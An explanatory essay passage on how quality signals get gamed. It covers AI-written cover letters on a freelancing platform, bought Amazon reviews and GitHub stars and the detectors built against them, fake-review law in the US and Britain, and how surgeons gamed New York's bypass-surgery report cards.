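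This test has outcomes only for workers whom employers hired, and these selective labels probably make letters look less useful than they were. It also measures outcomes by star ratings, which employers inflate. If almost every completed job gets five stars, there is little variation for any signal to predict.

However, inflation alone can't explain the result. The time a worker spent on an application predicted five-star completion almost as well after March 2024 as before ChatGPT. The ratings therefore still contained some information about the work, but the letters no longer predicted it.

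Employers only partly noticed that cover letters had no measurable relation to completed work, and were still willing to pay $14.85 for a better letter. The average employer in the data posted fewer than two of these jobs in either period, which is far too few to learn which signals work. The platform has data on every job and could tell employers which signals predict completed work.

Employers also put more weight on reputation, whose value rose from $27.96 to $46.24. Galdin and Silbert measured reputation with the platform's internal score, which is based mostly on past performance and ratings. Employers can't see the score, but they can see much of what goes into it. The score still predicted five-star completion after March 2024. The greater weight on reputation makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. It also gives workers more to lose from a bad rating, which could make employers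 even more reluctant to give one.

### A simulated market without letters

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up hiring worse workers. Language models may also have made freelancers more productive or changed the jobs that employers outsource. To isolate the effect of losing the letters as a signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT.

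In the model, each worker has an ability level and a minimum price for the job. More able workers find it easier to put effort into an application, so they send better letters on average. Employers see the letter, the bid and the worker's record, and choose the applicant who seems to offer the most for the money. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' bids and effort, without observing it directly. They assumed that workers had chosen both sensibly given their chances of being hired.

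By this measure, a worker at the 80th percentile of ability was worth $97 more to an employer than one at the 20th percentile. Letters had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, whereas workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers tended to have slightly higher minimum prices.

When the researchers removed the letters from the model, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers could no longer recognise the best workers, who often couldn't afford to match the lowest bids. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers were slightly better off because lower wages more than made up for the weaker workers.

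These results describe a hypothetical market in which letters carry no information at all. In the real market, employers still gave them some weight in 2024. The simulation also keeps the number of applicants fixed, whereas the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Employers were receiving about 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

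The observed changes only partly match the simulation. Average winning bids fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, which is consistent with it. But the share of jobs that workers completed fell by only about 1%. If employers were hiring much weaker programmers, more jobs should have failed, unless language models were helping those programmers with the work as well as the letter. It isn't possible to tell from the data whether employers hired weaker programmers, so the 19% and 14% figures are better read as estimates of how much the letters had been worth than as measurements of what happened to hiring.

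### Other evidence on machine-written applications

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform and its writing tool. They compared workers who gained access to the tool with those who didn't, before and after its introduction. Access led to better-tailored letters and more callbacks, and weaker writers' letters improved most. A worker can therefore gain from the tool even as it makes everyone's letters less informative, just as a seller gained from the fast-reply badge while it still impressed buyers.

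*Labor market signals* (2026), another study of cover letters, also finds that language models help lower-quality applicants most and make letters less informative. Unlike Cui and colleagues, it finds no increase in interview invitations, because the models mainly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters that people had written themselves more highly. That preference is useful only if recruiters can recognise such letters, and employers on Freelancer.com cannot see who has used the platform's tool.

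The loss of information may not be inevitable. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a forthcoming paper, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that generative AI can make skilled applicants either harder or easier to identify, depending on the conditions. If the best programmers also got the most out of a writing tool, their letters would stand out more, and employers could rely more on letters to judge skill. The finding that weaker writers gained most on Freelancer.com suggests the opposite, although a weak writer may be an excellent programmer.

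The kind of writing help also matters. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that earlier research in a similar market contradicted the idea that writing works as a costly signal. Their data suggest a possible reason. Before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but not measurably for general quality, such as correct grammar. A tool that only corrects spelling would then leave the useful part of the signal intact, while one that reads the job post and writes a specific reply would destroy it.

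Freelancer.com still has one signal that predicts good work, the time a worker spends on an application. Employers can't see it, so workers have had no reason to manipulate it. If the platform began to rank applicants by time spent, workers could open the job post, let the tool write the letter and wait five minutes before sending it. A short paid trial task would be harder to fake, because the employer would see some of the actual work, but a language model might complete that too. The trial would then be useful only if the worker could use the same model on the real job.

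## Bought reviews on Amazon and bought stars on GitHub

Employers on the freelancing platform rated too generously, but they were rating workers they had hired, whereas some Amazon sellers pay strangers to post five-star reviews of products the strangers may never open. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found such sellers in the private Facebook groups where they recruit reviewers. Earlier researchers mostly had to infer which reviews were fake, but this team could see which products appeared in the groups and when, so it could compare each product's record on Amazon before, during and after a campaign.

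### How sellers buy a review

Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 of these groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day, though some sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups. Facebook periodically deleted groups, and new ones soon appeared.

A seller posts a photo of, say, a cordless vacuum cleaner, and an interested member replies by private message. To avoid alerting Amazon, the seller gives the reviewer search terms instead of a link. The reviewer buys the vacuum cleaner, posts a five-star review and gets the price back through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, averaging $6.24. According to the 2021 version of *The Market for Fake Reviews*, sellers typically ask reviewers to wait ten days before posting, and they recruit only people in the United States who have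 reviewed products before. Because the reviewer bought the vacuum cleaner, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase, one of the features its rating formula favours.

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked about 1,500 products from the groups, as randomly as they could. Few were new products that needed a first review. The median product already had 45 reviews, and only 94 products were in their first month on Amazon. The sampled products had an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for products in the same search results. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

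### Which sellers gain most

Sherry He (2023), in *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, calculates how many extra sales a bought review must bring in to pay for itself. If λ is the seller's margin as a share of the price, c is Amazon's commission, τ is sales tax and F is the PayPal fee, the break-even number is

(1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c).

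The numerator is the cost of one review and the denominator is the profit on one ordinary sale, both as shares of the price.

Suppose two products each sell for $25 with an 8% commission, but one costs $15 to make and the other costs $20. A bought review costs the first seller about $19.40, including $15 for the product and $4.40 in tax and fees. That seller earns $8 on an ordinary sale, so it needs 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of the review. The second seller spends $24.40 on a review and earns $3 on an ordinary sale, so it needs 8.1 extra sales.

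If the worse product also costs less to make, Spence's condition is reversed, because its seller pays less for the signal and earns more from each sale. But some economists have argued that fake reviews can work like advertising. Someone who buys a good product may come back or recommend it, so its seller has more to gain from a first sale. In that case, sellers of better products would buy most of the reviews, and a bought five-star rating would still indicate a good product.

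### Ratings and sales during and after a campaign

The two theories differ on what happens once the seller stops paying for reviews. Later customers should be satisfied if it is sellers of good products who buy reviews, and should complain if it is sellers of bad ones.

During the campaigns, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. That increase disappeared within two to four weeks. Estimated sales went from about 16 units a week to 20, and products moved up in Amazon's search results. When recruiting stopped, sales and ratings began to fall. The products' overall average rating ended lower than it started, although they kept most of their improved search position for at least two months.

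The share of one-star reviews was 70% higher after the campaigns than before them, and the increase was especially large for new products and those with few reviews. These one-star reviews also discussed product quality more. This is evidence against the advertising theory, though later buyers may have been harsher partly because the inflated rating had raised their expectations, which would also mean the rating had misled them.

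Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising during a campaign, so reviews may not explain all of the extra sales. To isolate the effect of reviews, the researchers used an event in mid-March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted a large number of reviews without its usual delay. Sellers who had started campaigns around that date paid for reviews but got no lasting increase in them. After matching products by age, rating and number of reviews, the researchers compared 48 products from these sellers with 987 whose campaigns began at other times.

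They measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, in which 1 is the best-selling product. The unlucky products' rank numbers rose by about 22% as their sales worsened. The others' fell by about 16%, leaving them 31% lower than if they had risen as much as the unlucky products' did. The two groups didn't differ measurably in prices, coupons or advertising after recruiting began. However, all the unlucky campaigns began just as the Covid pandemic was changing what people bought. The researchers subtracted weekly changes common to all products, but a few unusual products could still affect the result because the unlucky group had only 48, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

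Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products in the Facebook groups, compared with 23% for other products. The deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photos than those that remained, and 98% of them were verified purchases. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, when most campaigns were already over.

### Finding buyers through shared reviewers

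In an ordinary market, two unrelated products rarely share a reviewer. If each product has 50 reviewers drawn at random from a million customers, they will share 50 × 50 / 1,000,000 reviewers on average, or one for every 400 pairs of products. If both sellers recruit from the same pool of 1,000 paid reviewers, the two products will share 2.5 on average.

In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) used this difference to build a detector, with data they had collected by 2022. They drew a network of about 1,500 products from the Facebook groups and 2,714 competitors, and linked any two products that shared a reviewer. One of the most useful of the four measures they calculated for each product was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of the product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. If a blender shares reviewers with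 four products, those four form six pairs. If five of the pairs also share reviewers, the blender's coefficient is 5/6, which suggests that all five products use the same pool of reviewers.

The researchers trained a random forest on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. In the table, AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen buyer of reviews a higher score than a randomly chosen competitor, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

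| Information used | AUC | Review buyers caught | Competitors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 0.890 | 80% | 16% |
| Product data, such as ratings and timing | 0.874 | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.857 | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything combined | 0.932 | 83% | 12% |

The network does only slightly better than product data, and the text model flagged fewer competitors. The stronger argument for the network is that it is harder to fake. A paid reviewer can easily change the wording of a review, and a seller can spread reviews over several weeks. But a seller who wants to share fewer reviewers with other sellers needs a larger pool to draw from. Cutting the average overlap from 2.5 to 0.25 takes 10,000 reviewers instead of 1,000, and each must have an American account with a history of reviews. Paid reviewers also have reason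 to work for many sellers. Those interviewed for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) belonged to six Facebook groups on average, and one belonged to 25.

The network may look more useful in this sample than it would elsewhere, because all the known buyers came from the same set of Facebook groups. A seller who recruited through another channel might share few reviewers with them. The researchers also tried the method on about 65,000 products in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, without knowing which had bought reviews. They sorted the products into 20 clusters, two of which contained 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the suspected buyers. This was not an independent test, because the researchers identified the suspected buyers with their own model, which relies heavily on the same network measures.

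Even a good detector makes too many mistakes to justify automatic bans. Suppose sellers bought reviews for 500 of 10,000 products. The combined model would catch about 415 of those products and wrongly flag more than 1,100 others, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Amazon could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more products with bought reviews. He and Hollenbeck's team suggests moving suspected products down the search results, which removes the benefit of buying reviews without removing the seller. The team also warns that if Amazon banned sellers, some would buy fake reviews for their competitors.

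### Six million suspected fake stars

A GitHub star is cheaper to fake than an Amazon review because it doesn't require buying a product. GitHub is the main site where programmers publish and share software, in project folders called repositories. Any user can star a repository to show approval or to bookmark it, and programmers often use star counts to decide whose code to trust. They might use download counts the same way when choosing add-ons for AI agents, and those counts are just as easy to inflate. Merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. Some start-ups buy them to impress investors, and criminals buy them to make malware look popular.

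In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, Hao He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026) built StarScout, a tool to find bought stars in public records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for two patterns that merchants can't easily avoid, because they have to use either new accounts, which have almost no other activity, or old ones, which they have to use repeatedly and on schedule.

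The first pattern, the low-activity signature, is an account that stars one repository, takes at most one other action there on the same day, and then becomes inactive. Real people also sign up and lose interest, so StarScout counts these stars only if a repository has at least 50 of them.

The second is the lockstep signature, a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day window, which can differ for each repository. Finding the largest such groups exactly is computationally hard, so StarScout uses a faster search method that can miss some groups. Facebook had used the same method against fake likes.

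The two signatures flagged about 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep signature. Some of these repositories had fake stars their owners hadn't bought, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. This disguise is free on GitHub, whereas an Amazon reviewer would have to buy something to get another verified review. To exclude such repositories, Hao He and colleagues kept only those where more than 10% of all stars were fake and at least one month had more than 50 fake stars, making up more than half of that month's total. This left 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns, involving 3.81 million suspected fake stars and about 301,000 accounts.

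Campaigns became much more common in 2024. In July of that year, StarScout linked 16.7% of the repositories receiving at least 50 stars to a campaign. Many of the suspected repositories had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably traps for people who downloaded them. Very few campaigns led to real use. Only 229 of the repositories were linked to published software packages, and about 70% of those packages were not used by any other published package.

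### How many fake stars StarScout finds

Hao He's team tested StarScout on a known malware campaign rather than buying stars themselves, because they didn't want to fund the merchants. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories, a recall of 81%, and 76% of the 15,672 accounts involved. Recall may be lower for other buyers, since a start-up might buy stars from more careful merchants or offer real people gifts in exchange for them.

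Recall doesn't show how many repositories StarScout flags wrongly, and nobody outside GitHub can easily tell whether a given star is real. The researchers therefore checked how many of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% had, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the shares were 57% and 3.5%. Among repositories identified only by the low-activity signature, 14% of those flagged before filtering had disappeared, compared with 79% of those that remained after it.

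This is good evidence that StarScout finds repositories that GitHub considers harmful. It is weaker evidence that StarScout finds purchased stars, because GitHub also removes repositories for malware and piracy. Even if StarScout were right 99% of the time, it would wrongly flag about 180 repositories. StarScout's developers say that its findings alone don't justify punishing anyone.

### Whether fake stars attract real ones

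A start-up that buys stars hopes that a popular-looking project will attract real users. To test this, the researchers estimated how the number of real stars a repository gains in a month depends on its real and fake stars in earlier months. With both kinds of star on a logarithmic scale, their main regression is

real(t) = 0.364 real(t−1) + 0.148 real(t−2) + 0.097 total real(t−3)
 + 0.074 fake(t−1) + 0.029 fake(t−2) − 0.045 total fake(t−3)
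 + a constant for each repository + a constant for each month.

real(t−1) is the number of real stars gained in the previous month, and total real(t−3) is the total number of real stars up to three months ago. The constant for each repository accounts for lasting differences, such as one project being more useful than another. Because of the logarithms, the coefficients relate percentage changes. A 1% increase in fake stars in one month goes with 0.074% more real stars in the next, while a 1% increase in real stars goes with 0.364% more, about five times as much.

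Suppose two similar projects each run a single campaign in March, and one buys 100 stars while the other buys 200. If the first project gains 100 real stars in each later month, the fake-star coefficients predict that the second will gain about 105 real stars in April, 102 in May and 97 a month from June onwards. This calculation leaves out the few more real stars that any extra ones in April would bring in later. A second version of the regression, which treats differences between repositories as random, gave fake-star coefficients that were smaller but had the same signs.

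The extra purchase therefore brings in about seven real stars over two months and then loses about three a month. Hao He and colleagues suggest that visitors may notice when a project has many stars but little other activity. But the regression doesn't prove that fake stars drive people away. An inexperienced developer might both buy stars and let the project decline. Most repositories in the data also had too short a history for a stricter test of cause and effect.

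The reversal does not deter criminals. About 84% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days, so their owners had no long-term popularity to lose.

### Why past deletions make poor labels

A platform's deletions record what it believed about each review, not whether somebody paid for it. Deleted reviews are an obvious source of training data for a detector, but a platform that uses them this way is treating its own past judgments as outcomes.

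Suppose a platform has 1,000 reviews, of which 200 are fake. Its current filter deletes 120 of the fake ones and 40 genuine ones. The platform trains two new detectors and uses the deletions as the right answers. Detector A copies the filter exactly. Detector B flags 180 of the fake reviews, including all 120 that the filter caught, and no genuine ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
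| Agreement with past deletions | 100% | 90% |
| Reviews correctly classified | 88% | 98% |

A looks perfect when judged by past deletions, while B seems to make 100 mistakes. These are 60 fake reviews that the filter missed and 40 genuine reviews that the filter wrongly deleted. The platform would choose A and go on missing the same 80 fakes. According to the network study, a detector can't learn from this kind of data to recognise fake reviews that already evade the platform's filters.

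Retraining doesn't help if the platform deletes whatever A flags and trains the next detector on those deletions, because the next detector learns A's mistakes as correct answers. This is an extreme form of performative prediction, since the prediction produces the whole outcome. Delays add another error. Half of Amazon's deletions come after 53 days, so a detector trained on last month's reviews would learn to treat many fake ones as genuine. A platform's count of removed reviews also can't show whether it is succeeding against fake reviews, because the count goes up if the filter improves, if sellers buy more reviews, or if the platform deletes more genuine ones.

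Researchers have often used fake reviews written for a study as labelled examples instead, which causes a different problem. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) compared reviews by paid study participants with reviews from Amazon. A model could tell the participants' reviews from Amazon's almost as well when the participants were truthful as when they were deceptive. It had apparently learned to recognise where a review came from, which doesn't help find fakes on Amazon itself.

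The Facebook groups gave better labels because sellers there openly asked for reviews. But the groups covered only one channel, and some of the competitors may have bought reviews elsewhere. A platform could reduce this gap by investigating a random sample of products, whatever their scores, using payment records, messages and interviews that its detector doesn't use. This would cost more per label than counting deletions, but a few hundred of these labels would be enough to reveal a filter that misses 40% of fakes.

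### What language models change

Writing is a small part of the cost of a fake Amazon review. In the earlier example, the seller of the $25 product spends $19.40 on the product, taxes and fees, and a language model doesn't reduce any of those costs. It does save the reviewer a few minutes and produce fluent English, which once helped to distinguish these paid American reviewers from bots and cheap foreign labour. The text model in the network study used reviews from before ChatGPT, so its AUC of 0.857 probably overstates how well it would work on today's reviews. The network model should lose less accuracy, because a language model doesn't enlarge the pool of reviewers.

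Review sites that don't require a purchase have lost more protection. Where anyone can review a plumber or a restaurant, having to write a believable story was one of the main obstacles to faking a review. GitHub has a similar problem. In the data up to 2024, most accounts in star campaigns did almost nothing except give stars. Hao He's team regarded comments and code contributions as considerably harder to fake, but about 15% of the accounts already had more realistic activity, including new repositories and code. AI agents can write working code and discuss it, so ordinary-looking activity is now weaker evidence that an account belongs to a real programmer.

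Detecting machine-written text wouldn't solve this, even if a detector never made a mistake, because an honest customer may use a language model to turn rough notes into a review and a paid reviewer may write by hand. The use of a language model is therefore at most a weak signal of whether a review reflects a real, unpaid opinion, which is the outcome that matters. Penalising text that a detector flags would also let paid reviewers look honest easily, by adding a few spelling mistakes.

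Tests of such detectors can go wrong in the same way as the study with paid participants. If one language model wrote all the fake reviews and all the genuine ones come from old Amazon pages, a detector can score well by recognising the model's style or the age of the reviews. A fair test needs honest and dishonest reviews from the same site and period, with machine-written examples of both.

### The law in the United States and Britain

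A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), it forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product, including those a language model invents. Businesses also may not make payment for a review depend on whether it is positive or negative, as the sellers in the Facebook groups do. The rule also bans undisclosed reviews by company insiders, supposedly independent review sites that a business secretly controls, certain ways of suppressing bad reviews, and fake followers or likes. A court can impose a penalty of more than $53,000 per violation.

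Enforcement began slowly, and by December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case (DLA Piper, 2025). That case was against Growth Cave, a company accused of false earnings claims, whose testimonials allegedly came from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for it. The FTC also sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies that December. In April 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement for children's growth, over fake reviews by employees and rewards for five-star reviews, among other claims.

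In May 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posted five-star reviews for repair businesses that didn't exist. According to the complaint, as described in Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the company employed no technicians. The largest recent settlement involving reviews is with the fashion retailer Shein, which agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million. The Federal Trade Commission also accused Shein of misleading customers about delivery times and the origin of its cotton, so the payment wasn't for fake reviews alone (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability, but the order prohibits it from suppressing negative reviews.

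The FTC has become more lenient towards companies that supply writing tools. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering to generate reviews. It later cancelled the order, concluding that the complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation, according to a summary on Mondaq.

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. Nobody may submit or commission one, or hide that a reviewer received a reward. The Act also requires businesses that publish reviews, including marketplaces, to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies without going to court first. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the authority had opened 20 investigations under its new powers by October 2026, and that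 since April 2026 it had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. These figures cover all kinds of consumer cases, including parking and heating oil.

Fines on this scale could make bought reviews unprofitable even if regulators caught very few of them. If a review of the $25 product brings in five extra sales, the seller makes $40 and spends $19.40, a gain of about $21. A penalty of $53,000 per review would wipe out that gain on average if the seller had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of paying it. But this only works if a court can reach the seller. The researchers found American trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products in the Facebook groups, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. These sellers are more likely to be penalized by losing their place in Amazon's search results, but in 2020 they mostly kept it.

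## Surgeon and hospital report cards

Scores based directly on outcomes can be gamed, though they seem to avoid the problem of bought reviews. New York State has published such scores for heart bypass surgery since December 1990. In this operation, the surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. The state scores hospitals and surgeons by how many of their patients die, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons can improve their scores without operating any better, because they help choose their patients and hospitals record how ill those patients are.

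New York was the first American state to require such reports. It did so in 1989 after finding large differences in surgical results, as Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues recount in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026). According to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*, the state first gave the New York Times results for hospitals identified only by number, then named the hospitals a day later. The state released figures for individual surgeons after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Pennsylvania began publishing report cards in November 1992.

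### How the score adjusts for risk

New York hospitals report whether each bypass patient died there after the operation and which of roughly 40 conditions the patient had, such as diabetes or kidney failure. The state then fits a logistic regression like the one for mortgage defaults, as Cutler, Huckman and Landrum explain in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (2004). A patient's chance of death is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is now calculated from the recorded conditions.

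Suppose s is −4.6 for a patient with no recorded conditions, which gives a 1% chance of death. If kidney failure adds 1.5 and a recent heart attack adds 0.9, a patient with both has an s of −2.2 and a 10% chance. Adding up these probabilities for all of a surgeon's patients gives the expected number of deaths. The published score is

risk-adjusted mortality = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide mortality.

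The table compares two surgeons in a state where 2.5% of bypass patients die.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 1% risk | 180 | 100 |
| Patients with a 10% risk | 20 | 100 |
| Observed deaths | 5 | 9 |
| Unadjusted mortality | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Expected deaths | 3.8 | 11 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| Risk-adjusted mortality | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Surgeon B loses almost twice as many patients but has the better score. Chance could plausibly explain both results. An average surgeon with A's patients would have five or more deaths about a third of the time. The state therefore flags only hospitals whose results differ from the average by a statistically significant amount. It also publishes late. The results for 1999 came out in September 2002.

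### Raising the score without better surgery

A surgeon can improve the score by avoiding patients whose risk the model understates. Suppose ten of Surgeon B's high-risk patients are very frail, a condition that is not recorded, and their real chance of dying in surgery is 30%. They account for three of B's nine deaths but only one of the 11 expected deaths. If B turns them away, B has six deaths against ten expected, and the risk-adjusted rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5%. If five of the ten then die without surgery, that is two more deaths than if B had operated. Refusing patients whose risk the model measures correctly would barely change the score, because observed and expected deaths would fall together.

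*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons why surgeons might avoid very ill patients even if they have no information about those patients beyond what the model uses. First, a mediocre surgeon may do nearly as well as an excellent one on healthy patients, and so can hide the difference by operating only on them, much as a poor forecaster can by answering only easy questions. Second, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals help it much less.

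The other way is to record more risk factors. Suppose Surgeon A's hospital starts recording a lung disease in 60 of the 180 low-risk patients, which raises their predicted risk from 1% to 3%. Expected deaths rise from 3.8 to 5.0, and A now has exactly average mortality. New York refits its model every year, so if every hospital over-records the disease, the model will give it less weight, as happened with the fast-reply badge. Hospitals that record it honestly then get too little credit for patients who really have it.

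Risk factors rose sharply after the programme began. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that actual mortality among New York's bypass patients fell by about a fifth, from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992. Risk-adjusted mortality fell further, by about two-fifths, from 4.17% to 2.45%, because expected mortality rose from 2.62% to 3.54%. More than half of the improvement in the adjusted rate therefore came from patients being recorded as sicker.

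Green and Wintfeld (1995) found in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* that the recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% between 1989 and 1991, and the share with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. They estimated that the increase in recorded risk factors accounted for 41% of the fall in risk-adjusted mortality. Not all of the increase was dishonest, since hospitals had little reason to keep complete records before the state used them for scoring, and some patients may really have been sicker. But the part of the fall that came from more thorough records did not reflect better surgery.

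### Following all heart attack patients

If deaths among bypass patients fall, surgeons may have improved or may have chosen healthier patients. Because of selective labels, data on the operated patients alone can't show which happened. Dranove and colleagues therefore also studied people who might have needed a bypass, whether or not they got one. They used records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, covering about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients usually stay at the hospital where they first arrive, so hospitals have little chance to select them. About 16% of the 1994 patients had a bypass within a year.

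The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in all other states, and then with those in only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. They measured how ill each patient was by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission. This measure is crude, but a hospital can't raise it by recording more conditions.

| Average hospital costs in the year before admission | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
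|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, three neighbouring states | $3,055 | $3,318 | +8.6% |
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, three neighbouring states | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |

The average health of heart attack patients changed in almost the same way in both groups of states, but bypass patients became healthier much faster where states published report cards. Dranove and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, report cards reduced the average illness of bypass patients by about 4% to 5% relative to all other states.

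A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital during the previous year. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital, were no more likely to have a bypass and were 1.5 to 1.7 points less likely to have angioplasty, which widens the artery with a small balloon. Patients also waited longer for treatment.

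Sicker patients did worse afterwards. Their chance of being readmitted within a year rose by about 2.1 points for heart failure and by 0.4 points for another heart attack. Their one-year mortality rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. Healthier patients benefited slightly, with 0.2 points fewer heart failure readmissions. Hospital spending rose by 3% to 4% on average, but the increase was smaller and not statistically significant in the comparison with neighbouring states.

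Report cards also seem to have had one of their intended effects. Teaching hospitals, which are probably better on average, took a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

The evidence of patient selection is stronger than the evidence on how much harm it did. Heart failure readmissions among sicker patients rose by more than angioplasty fell, so missed operations can't explain the whole rise. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care, some of which they could not observe, also contributed. Because only two states published report cards, anything else that changed in those states could look like an effect of publication. The readmission results held, though, when the analysis allowed the two states to have a different trend from the rest.

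### Evidence that surgery improved

Cutler and colleagues studied what happened to hospitals in New York after the state flagged them for high mortality. They used monthly records from 1991 to 1999 to compare each hospital before and after its first flag, subtracting yearly changes common to all hospitals.

In the first year after being flagged, a hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of the average hospital's volume. The decline was entirely among patients with below-average predicted risk. The number of high-risk patients did not measurably change, though one would expect it to fall if flagged hospitals had started turning them away. Risk-adjusted mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the flag, and stayed lower for three years.

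Some of this improvement may not be real. A hospital gets a high-mortality flag partly through bad luck, and its luck will usually be better later. However, mortality at hospitals with a low-mortality flag rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole change. The effect of recording is harder to rule out, because Cutler and colleagues predicted each patient's risk from conditions the hospitals themselves recorded. A flagged hospital that began to record more conditions would seem to have fewer low-risk patients and lower adjusted mortality, even if its surgeons changed nothing. This could explain part of the fall in mortality, though not the fall in total patients.

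Jonathan Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, separated two reasons surgeons might improve in response to Pennsylvania's report cards: patients might go elsewhere, and surgeons learned how they compared with their colleagues. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information unrelated to patient demand as to profit incentives. A confidential report to each surgeon might therefore achieve much of the improvement while giving surgeons less reason to avoid sick patients.

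The scores also remained informative. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Performance had no measurable effect on later market share, but the surgeons with the highest patient mortality were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Their departure can improve overall results even if no individual surgeon improves.

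### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree most sharply because they counted different patients. When Dranove and colleagues applied their method only to people who had a bypass, report cards appeared to lower one-year mortality in New York and Pennsylvania by about 1 point. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) had reported a similar result, estimating that 30-day mortality in New York fell by 0.7 points. When Dranove and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for all heart attack patients, they found no fall in mortality and worse results for the sickest.

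Studies of access to surgery differ for a similar reason. Nowamagbe Omoigui and colleagues (1996) found that the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio received more high-risk patients from New York after publication began, which suggested that New York surgeons were refusing them. Peterson and colleagues looked at all elderly New Yorkers who had a bypass and found that the share who left the state for it fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. They also found that heart attack patients in New York became more likely to get a bypass. Dranove and colleagues found an increase too, but only among healthier patients. An average for all patients can therefore show no loss of access even if the sickest patients have lost some.

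Surveys suggest that some doctors changed whom they accepted. Dranove and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients. Surgeons who disliked the report cards had a reason to say this, but the cardiologists' answers and the Medicare records support their account.

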